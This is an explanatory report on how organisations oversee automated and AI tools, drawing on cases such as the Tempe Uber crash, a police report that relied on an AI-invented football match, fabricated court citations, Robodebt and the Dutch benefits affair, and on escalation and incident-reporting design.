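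The study did not measure how many errors the developers missed. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all were experienced users who mostly gave agents small tasks. Agents now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so developers may now plan tasks and monitor running agents differently. The interviews still show that a usage log of approvals and rejections would miss the limits a developer set beforehand, which may prevent more harm than her later review.

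### Loan applications that no analyst sees

Oversight can also depend on which cases reach a person. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study of German banks by the Berlin research institute HIIG, draws on interviews with people who work in lending. The banks' software gives each application a colour based on credit scores and other data. Green means approval and red means rejection. Yellow means the result is unclear, so a risk analyst reviews the file and decides.

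Most of this software follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, so the study is better evidence about how banks divide the work than about how people respond to modern AI. Dividing the work this way leaves some mistakes unchecked. If 800 of 1,000 applications come out green or red and 3% of those results are wrong, the bank will make 24 mistakes that no analyst sees, however carefully the analysts review the other 200 files.

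Front-desk staff meet the customers and could notice some of these mistakes, but they have no authority to change a clear result, so they need someone to pass the case to. René Stephan, a business adviser, recalled parents on parental leave. He would never have thought the bank could offer them a mortgage, but a caseworker told him, "Just process it manually." The correction depended on Stephan asking and on the caseworker being willing to depart from the standard process.

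HIIG also found that no individual or institution had a complete overview of the automated process. Some employees did not know whether their software used AI or fixed rules, or what its limitations were. HIIG warns that they may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much. For example, an employee who does not know that the software ignores future income has no reason to ask about a parent who is about to return to work. If the employee accepts the rejection, a log would record the decision as routine.

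### What people say and what the logs show

To study how people check Claude's answers, Anthropic has analysed conversations and asked users. For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), its researchers used an automated tool to analyse 9,830 conversations, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. The tool looked for 11 behaviours, including checking facts and asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

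Claude produced a finished item, such as a document, program or interactive tool, in 12.3% of the conversations. In these conversations, users gave more direction at the start but examined the result less.

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced a finished item |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Asking for further changes | +9.7 |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
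| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 |

With this many conversations, chance is unlikely to explain any of the differences. The fall in checking when Claude produced a finished item is surprising, because users asked for more changes in those conversations. Across the whole sample, people who asked for changes were much more likely to question Claude's reasoning and point out missing context.

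One explanation is that a polished document looks as if it needs no checking. But Anthropic points out that accuracy may matter less for some of these items, such as the design of a web page. Users may also have tested a program or shown a document to a colleague, which the conversation would not show.

The second study, Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026), suggests that such invisible checks are common. An AI interviewer spoke with 129 people who had registered for Anthropic's courses on using AI. About half (51%) described checking Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as source documents, their own data, a test or another person. A minority relied on reading the answer through.

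A supervisor who sees only the chat logs can miss most of the checking that employees do. Suppose 100 employees each produce a report with Claude, and 50 compare the figures with the original spreadsheet. If only five mention the comparison in the chat, the logs will show a checking rate of 5% instead of 50%.

The interviews, by contrast, probably overstate how much people check AI output. The participants had volunteered, most used AI daily, and people who sign up for a course on working well with AI are likely to check more than others. The participants also described their behaviour to an interviewer from the company whose product they were discussing. Someone who says she compares answers with a source may do so only for important work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants did some extra checking in nearly every task and still missed most of the silent errors.

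Staff therefore probably check AI output more often than the logs record and less often than they report in interviews. An employer could narrow the gap between the two estimates by asking staff to attach evidence of the check to the finished work, such as the page of a contract that supports a claim. The supervisor could then verify that evidence herself. Attaching it takes time, so it makes most sense for high-stakes documents.

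The interviews are more useful for learning why people fail to check. Sixty-two participants named an obstacle, and the most common was not knowing enough about the subject. Anthropic had expected them to name lack of time. Lack of knowledge also fits the cases of the developer who released software in a language they could not judge and the medical students who followed misleading explanations. More time or a reminder to be careful would do little to help these people.

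Some participants learned from their mistakes to check differently, though people can do this only when they discover the mistake. Eighteen participants gave a meaningful account of an error they had missed, and half of those said it had changed how they worked. Some began to require Claude to quote its source before making a recommendation, and others added an approval at each step of a long task.

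Anthropic recommends that people decide in advance which colleagues could judge work outside their own field. An employer could name an expert for each subject and give that person time to answer questions. Otherwise, an employee who doubts an AI's answer has to find a knowledgeable colleague herself and ask for a favour.

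## Investigations of failures, and how warnings are passed up

Usage logs and surveys rarely show what happened after an employee raised a doubt. Official investigators can often find out, because they can demand emails, compare drafts and question the people involved. They can establish the order of events, who knew about a problem and who could have stopped it.

Investigations of failures cannot establish how common those failures are. Investigators study cases that ended badly, and nobody opens an inquiry when a reviewer catches an error in time. Studying only the bad outcomes can also make warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose staff object to 300 of an organisation's 1,000 projects, and ten of those 300 end in disaster. Investigators will find an ignored warning before each of the ten disasters, but the other 290 projects turned out fine. The organisation needs a way to examine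 warnings quickly, because it cannot stop work each time someone objects.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian.

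Uber had designed the software to wait one second in an emergency so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. The delay also gave the operator time to act. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman the car hit and begin to react.

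The NTSB determines causes but does not assign blame. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's ineffective oversight of operators as a contributing factor. It called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, citing Parasuraman and Manzey among others. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. She could have watched the road, so she was not simply a scapegoat for a failure beyond her control. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

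Her supervisors could have seen whether she was doing it, because a camera in each car filmed the operator. But they rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even with so few checks, they found 18 operators who had broken the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the crash.

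She spent nearly a third of her last trip looking down towards the phone, so a supervisor who checked ten random moments of the recording would have seen her doing so in about three. Nobody knows whether she had behaved the same way on earlier shifts, but if she had, a supervisor could have discovered it with a few minutes of sampling.

Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second operator, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave both jobs to one person after it introduced a simpler tablet. The change let Uber run more cars, but it removed someone who could have spotted the pedestrian. It also weakened the reporting of violations. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but an operator working alone had no colleague in the car to notice her using a phone.

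After the crash, Uber put two people back in each car. It installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It also let any employee raise a concern and request a suspension of testing. The NTSB said the second operator and the new cameras began to address the oversight failures, but the NTSB had no data on how many lapses they prevented.

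### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, a safety advisory group run by Birmingham City Council decided that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should get no tickets for a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended this, partly because of disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam a year earlier. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), accepted that the police had recognised a high-risk event. But he concluded that they had exaggerated the part Maccabi fans played in the Amsterdam disorder, and attributed this to confirmation bias.

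The police stated in their written report that Maccabi had played West Ham United in November 2023, but there was no such match. An interviewee told Cooke's inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Anyone could have disproved it by looking up West Ham's results, but it passed through several layers of review.

The table combines findings by Cooke and by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee (*Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*, 2026) with allegations published by the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026). In August 2026, the IOPC was investigating five people, including the former chief constable, and had not yet decided whether any of them had a case to answer.

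| Layer | What happened to the AI material |
|---|---|
| Staff member who researched the match | Allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings |
| The force's intelligence structure | Did not get to check all the material in the written report |
| Senior officers | Prepared and approved the report |
| Safety advisory group | Did not challenge the police's evidence enough, according to the MPs |
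| Chief constable, questioned by MPs | Twice denied that the false match came from AI |

The group decided on the original ban on 16 October. The invented match did not cause that decision, because it first appeared in the report for the group's meeting on 24 October. However, the chair had said that the group would use this report to consider the matter afresh. The Home Affairs Committee also found that a police letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search, so some AI material had reached the group before the ban.

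The layers gave little protection because the people at each one worked from what the previous layer had supplied and could assume that someone earlier had verified it.

The group's chair did ask for better evidence, requesting a clearer rationale on 9 October and later a "robust" written report. But the requests went to the police, who already had a preferred option, and their answers contained more false claims than their first oral briefing had. A reviewer who doubts a claim should therefore get evidence from someone other than whoever made it. The Dutch police disputed parts of the report when The Sunday Times asked them about it in November.

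Staff also did not initially tell the chief constable about the AI search, which used Copilot without authorisation. On 1 December, he told MPs that the false match came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January, he told them that the force did not use AI, although others in the force knew about Copilot by then. He corrected his evidence on 12 January. The MPs concluded that he had not intentionally misled them, but criticised him for not finding out where the claim came from after they had asked him directly.

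The force has since paused its use of Copilot, according to The Jewish Chronicle. That removes one source of false claims, but the lack of checks also let through errors that had nothing to do with AI. For example, the report put the number of officers deployed in Amsterdam at 5,000. The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris.

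In its final report, the inspectorate called on the government to review public safety arrangements at events (Police Professional, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, 2026). The MPs had already suggested that the government consider an escalation process for advisory groups whose decisions may have wider consequences.

### Invented cases in court filings

Courts rely on lawyers to check the cases they cite. In *Ayinde*, a housing dispute with the London Borough of Haringey, a very junior barrister's claim cited five cases that did not exist. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* reports that the judge could not establish whether AI had invented them. He referred the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs. He particularly criticised the solicitors, who had called the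 false citations "cosmetic errors".

Two senior judges then considered the matter together with a second case, in the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). In *Al-Haroun*, the filings cited 45 cases, of which 18 did not exist. The client had done the legal research himself with AI tools. His solicitor was supposed to be the safeguard, but he relied on the research without checking it, as if it came from a lawyer.

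The court did not start contempt proceedings against either lawyer. In the barrister's case, it noted unresolved questions about the people who had trained and supervised her. It also said that heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties when using AI. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that in future hearings of this kind, the court will ask whether they have done so.

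This gives leaders a reason to keep evidence of what they did. A firm would do better to require someone to open every cited case in a legal database before filing, and to attach a copy, than to send staff a memo about being careful with AI. General reminders have had little effect in experiments. At three minutes each, checking 20 citations would take an hour. The check should catch nearly every invented case, because the checker only has to confirm that the case exists. It would be less reliable for real cases that do not support the lawyer's argument, because the checker would have to understand both the case and the argument.

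### Senior sign-off at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages on its shopping site. The Financial Times had seen a briefing note that mentioned a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note also mentioned new uses of AI whose safeguards were not yet fully established.

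The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg (*‘Proceed with caution’*, 2026) that it did not require this approval, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. The reports therefore do not establish that Amazon adopted the rule.

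Other companies may still consider requiring senior engineers to approve junior engineers' AI-assisted changes, because a senior engineer can spot problems that a junior one would miss. The difficulty is the workload. If 40 junior engineers each make ten such changes a week and eight senior engineers have to approve them, each senior engineer would review 50 changes a week, which takes 12.5 hours at 15 minutes each. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Under such pressure, many senior approvals would probably become as quick as the junior ones.

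A company could require senior approval only for changes that could do serious damage, much as the Swedish screening trial used a second radiologist only for high-risk scans. The company could then check a sample of the other changes.

The rule might also have missed the incident Amazon acknowledged. According to Amazon's account in *Governing AI Agents*, from the Wharton business school, an engineer caused the incident by acting on inaccurate information, and AI-written code was not at fault. If an AI tool supplied that information, a rule that covered only AI-written code would not have applied. Employers who want a second check on AI's influence have to consider the decisions people make with it as well as the files it produces.

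### Objections to Robodebt

Supervisors can also fail by blocking warnings from staff. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation, not AI, but warnings about AI could be blocked in the same way.

Between 2015 and 2019, the Robodebt scheme used tax data to calculate people's average earnings and automatically demanded that they repay welfare benefits, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024). Averaging can make people appear to owe money when they don't. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and was unemployed in the second. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have been earning while she claimed benefits. She would then have had to prove that she owed nothing.

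The Robodebt scheme claimed more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people. It ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Royal Commission (2023) investigated what had gone wrong and made 57 recommendations.

Staff had objected to robodebt from the beginning. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how an assistant director in the Department of Human Services expressed reservations in 2014 because the department was putting the proposal forward without testing it. Other public servants told the commission that they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service.

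Government lawyers also had doubts. The political scientist Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, places major responsibility on the heads of in-house legal teams, who did not pass on their staff's doubts. Ministers received no clear warning, so they could keep saying that the scheme was lawful. If doubts are not passed all the way up an organisation, its leaders may take the silence as approval.

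Fear made the problem worse. A government taskforce found that senior leaders who intimidated staff had created a culture in which employees felt unable to raise risks, according to SBS News. Colleagues often saw criticism as a delay to government policy. A form for reporting concerns would have changed little, because staff already knew whom to tell and expected to suffer for it.

An outside check also failed when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government departments, published a 2017 investigation of the scheme that left out concerns about its legality. The Canberra Times reports that the royal commission found this gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". An incomplete review can do more harm than no review, because those in charge can cite it against later critics.

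### The legal memo in the Dutch benefits affair

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay large sums. The authority also used a self-learning model to select benefit applications for checks, but the best-documented warning was about what its officials had done in a case called CAF 11 Hawaï.

On 13 March 2017, a specialist who advised the benefits department on legal and technical questions wrote a memo about the case. PwC, the accounting firm that later reconstructed the memo's history for the government, identifies her as Palmen. She strongly criticised the authority's conduct and advised it to compensate the parents, but it did not follow this advice, according to the record of a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

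Unlike the lawyers' doubts in Australia, the memo reached many people. At least ten officials received it in 2017, and officials discussed it again in 2019, but no serious action followed either time. According to a government letter, *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021), Parliament received part of the memo on 20 October 2020 and the whole text on 4 December, more than three and a half years after Palmen gave the advice.

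The memo was also hard to find. Auditors looking for missing documents on the case searched roughly three million files by file and folder name, not by content, and did not find it. A numbered register of warnings, naming the person who must answer each one, would have let an investigator find the memo in minutes.

In a letter about the case, the Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst, 2020) admitted that it had taken far too long to give critical signals from its staff the attention they deserved. For example, an official had asked how objections could have gone unanswered for two years.

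### The parts of an escalation path

These cases suggest six things that a warning needs if it is to have an effect. Applied to the head-scan tool, they might look like this:

- a defined trigger: any radiologist who sees the tool miss a bleed must report it;
- a named recipient: the report goes to the clinical safety officer, or to a named deputy;
- authority to stop the system: the officer can switch the tool off without asking the managers who bought it;
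- a time limit: she must decide within one working day whether to keep using it;
- protection for the person who speaks up: the hospital does not count the time spent reporting against the radiologist's productivity target, or punish her if the warning turns out to be wrong;
- feedback: the officer tells her what she decided and why.

A missed bleed clearly warrants a senior review. In less certain cases, the hospital can weigh the likely loss against the cost of the review, as in the rule for escalating single decisions.

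| Case | Parts that failed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Trigger, recipient | Nobody had to review the recordings regularly, and Uber's test division had no dedicated safety manager |
| West Midlands Police | Trigger, recipient | Staff did not disclose the AI search at first, and the chief constable did not learn of it in time |
| *Ayinde* | Recipient | The solicitors dismissed the invented cases as "cosmetic errors" |
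| Robodebt | Recipient, protection | Heads of legal teams did not pass on doubts, and staff were afraid to raise them |
| Dutch benefits affair | Authority, time limit, feedback | At least ten officials received the memo in 2017, but none of them secured a decision to compensate the parents |

The Amazon reports do not describe a blocked warning, so they do not fit in the table. The table also does not prove that the missing parts caused the harm. An organisation with all six parts could still ignore a good warning, and others may avoid disaster without any of them because their staff trust one another enough to speak freely.

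A trigger can also fail if people can decline to use it. British police can declare a "critical incident" when public confidence is at risk, which should involve the elected commissioner who oversees the force more closely. Cooke found that West Midlands Police did not declare one even after public concern had grown. The senior officers who had to decide were the same ones whose recommendation the public was questioning. A better rule would let someone outside the chain of command declare a critical incident.

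A warning can stop at each person who has to pass it on. If four managers in a row each pass on 80% of the warnings they receive, only 41% reach the top. If staff can also contact a safety officer directly, and that route works 60% of the time, about 76% of warnings get through by at least one route. This assumes that the two routes fail independently, which they may not, because an intimidating leader can discourage staff from using either.

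Organisations are probably most reluctant to grant the authority to stop a system, since a false alarm can be expensive. Uber employees gained the right to request a suspension of testing, but somebody else makes the decision. A hospital could go further and let any radiologist stop using the tool for her own patients, but require the safety officer's approval to switch it off for everyone. A mistaken stop would then do little harm, because radiologists can still read scans without the tool.

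### Duties to suspend and report

The EU AI Act turns some of these parts into legal duties for high-risk systems. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. When the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. The Act counts deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law as serious incidents.

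Under Article 73, the provider must normally send its own report to the authorities within 15 days of learning of the incident. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. Most incident reports for medical devices, such as the head-scan tool, follow separate EU rules.

The Act specifies what triggers action, who must be informed, that use must stop and, for the provider, a time limit. But these duties apply to the organisation as a whole. A hospital must suspend a tool once it has reason to consider it dangerous, and the Act does not specify how a radiologist's suspicion should reach the person who can suspend it. If doubts don't get past middle managers, the hospital might never recognise that its duty had begun.

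EU whistleblower law protects people from retaliation if they report breaches of the AI Act. Organisations with internal reporting channels must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. However, a radiologist who only suspects that an AI tool has become less accurate may have no breach to report, and three months is too long to wait for an answer about a tool used on scans every day.

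The deployer's duties do not apply yet, and they would not have prevented most of these failures had they been in force. Robodebt was not AI, and a general assistant such as Copilot would not normally count as high-risk. An employer that wants warnings about everyday AI tools to reach the right person will have to set up its own reporting process.

### Incident reporting in aviation and hospitals

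Aviation has the best-known system for encouraging people to report their own mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others in the United States have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. NASA has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

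The scheme protects people who report, sets a time limit, and sends reports to a recipient with no stake in hiding the problem. An employer could similarly send reports about AI errors to a safety team instead of the reporter's own manager. But the number of reports doesn't measure how many errors people leave out, so the scheme's popularity is weak evidence that its reports are complete.

Hospitals provide a rare estimate of how often staff report harmful events. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' incident reports with a separate review of the records of patients insured by Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people. Staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed patients. They hadn't thought most of the others needed reporting.

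This suggests that defining what must be reported matters as much as protecting the people who report it. An instruction to "report every bleed that the tool missed" is clearer than "report any concerns about the AI", which leaves each person to decide what counts. A hospital that introduces the clearer rule should expect more reports. Its managers could mistake the increase for a decline in the tool's accuracy, or praise a department for having few reports when its staff have stopped reporting. To avoid these mistakes, they would have to compare the reports with an independent check of a sample of scans.
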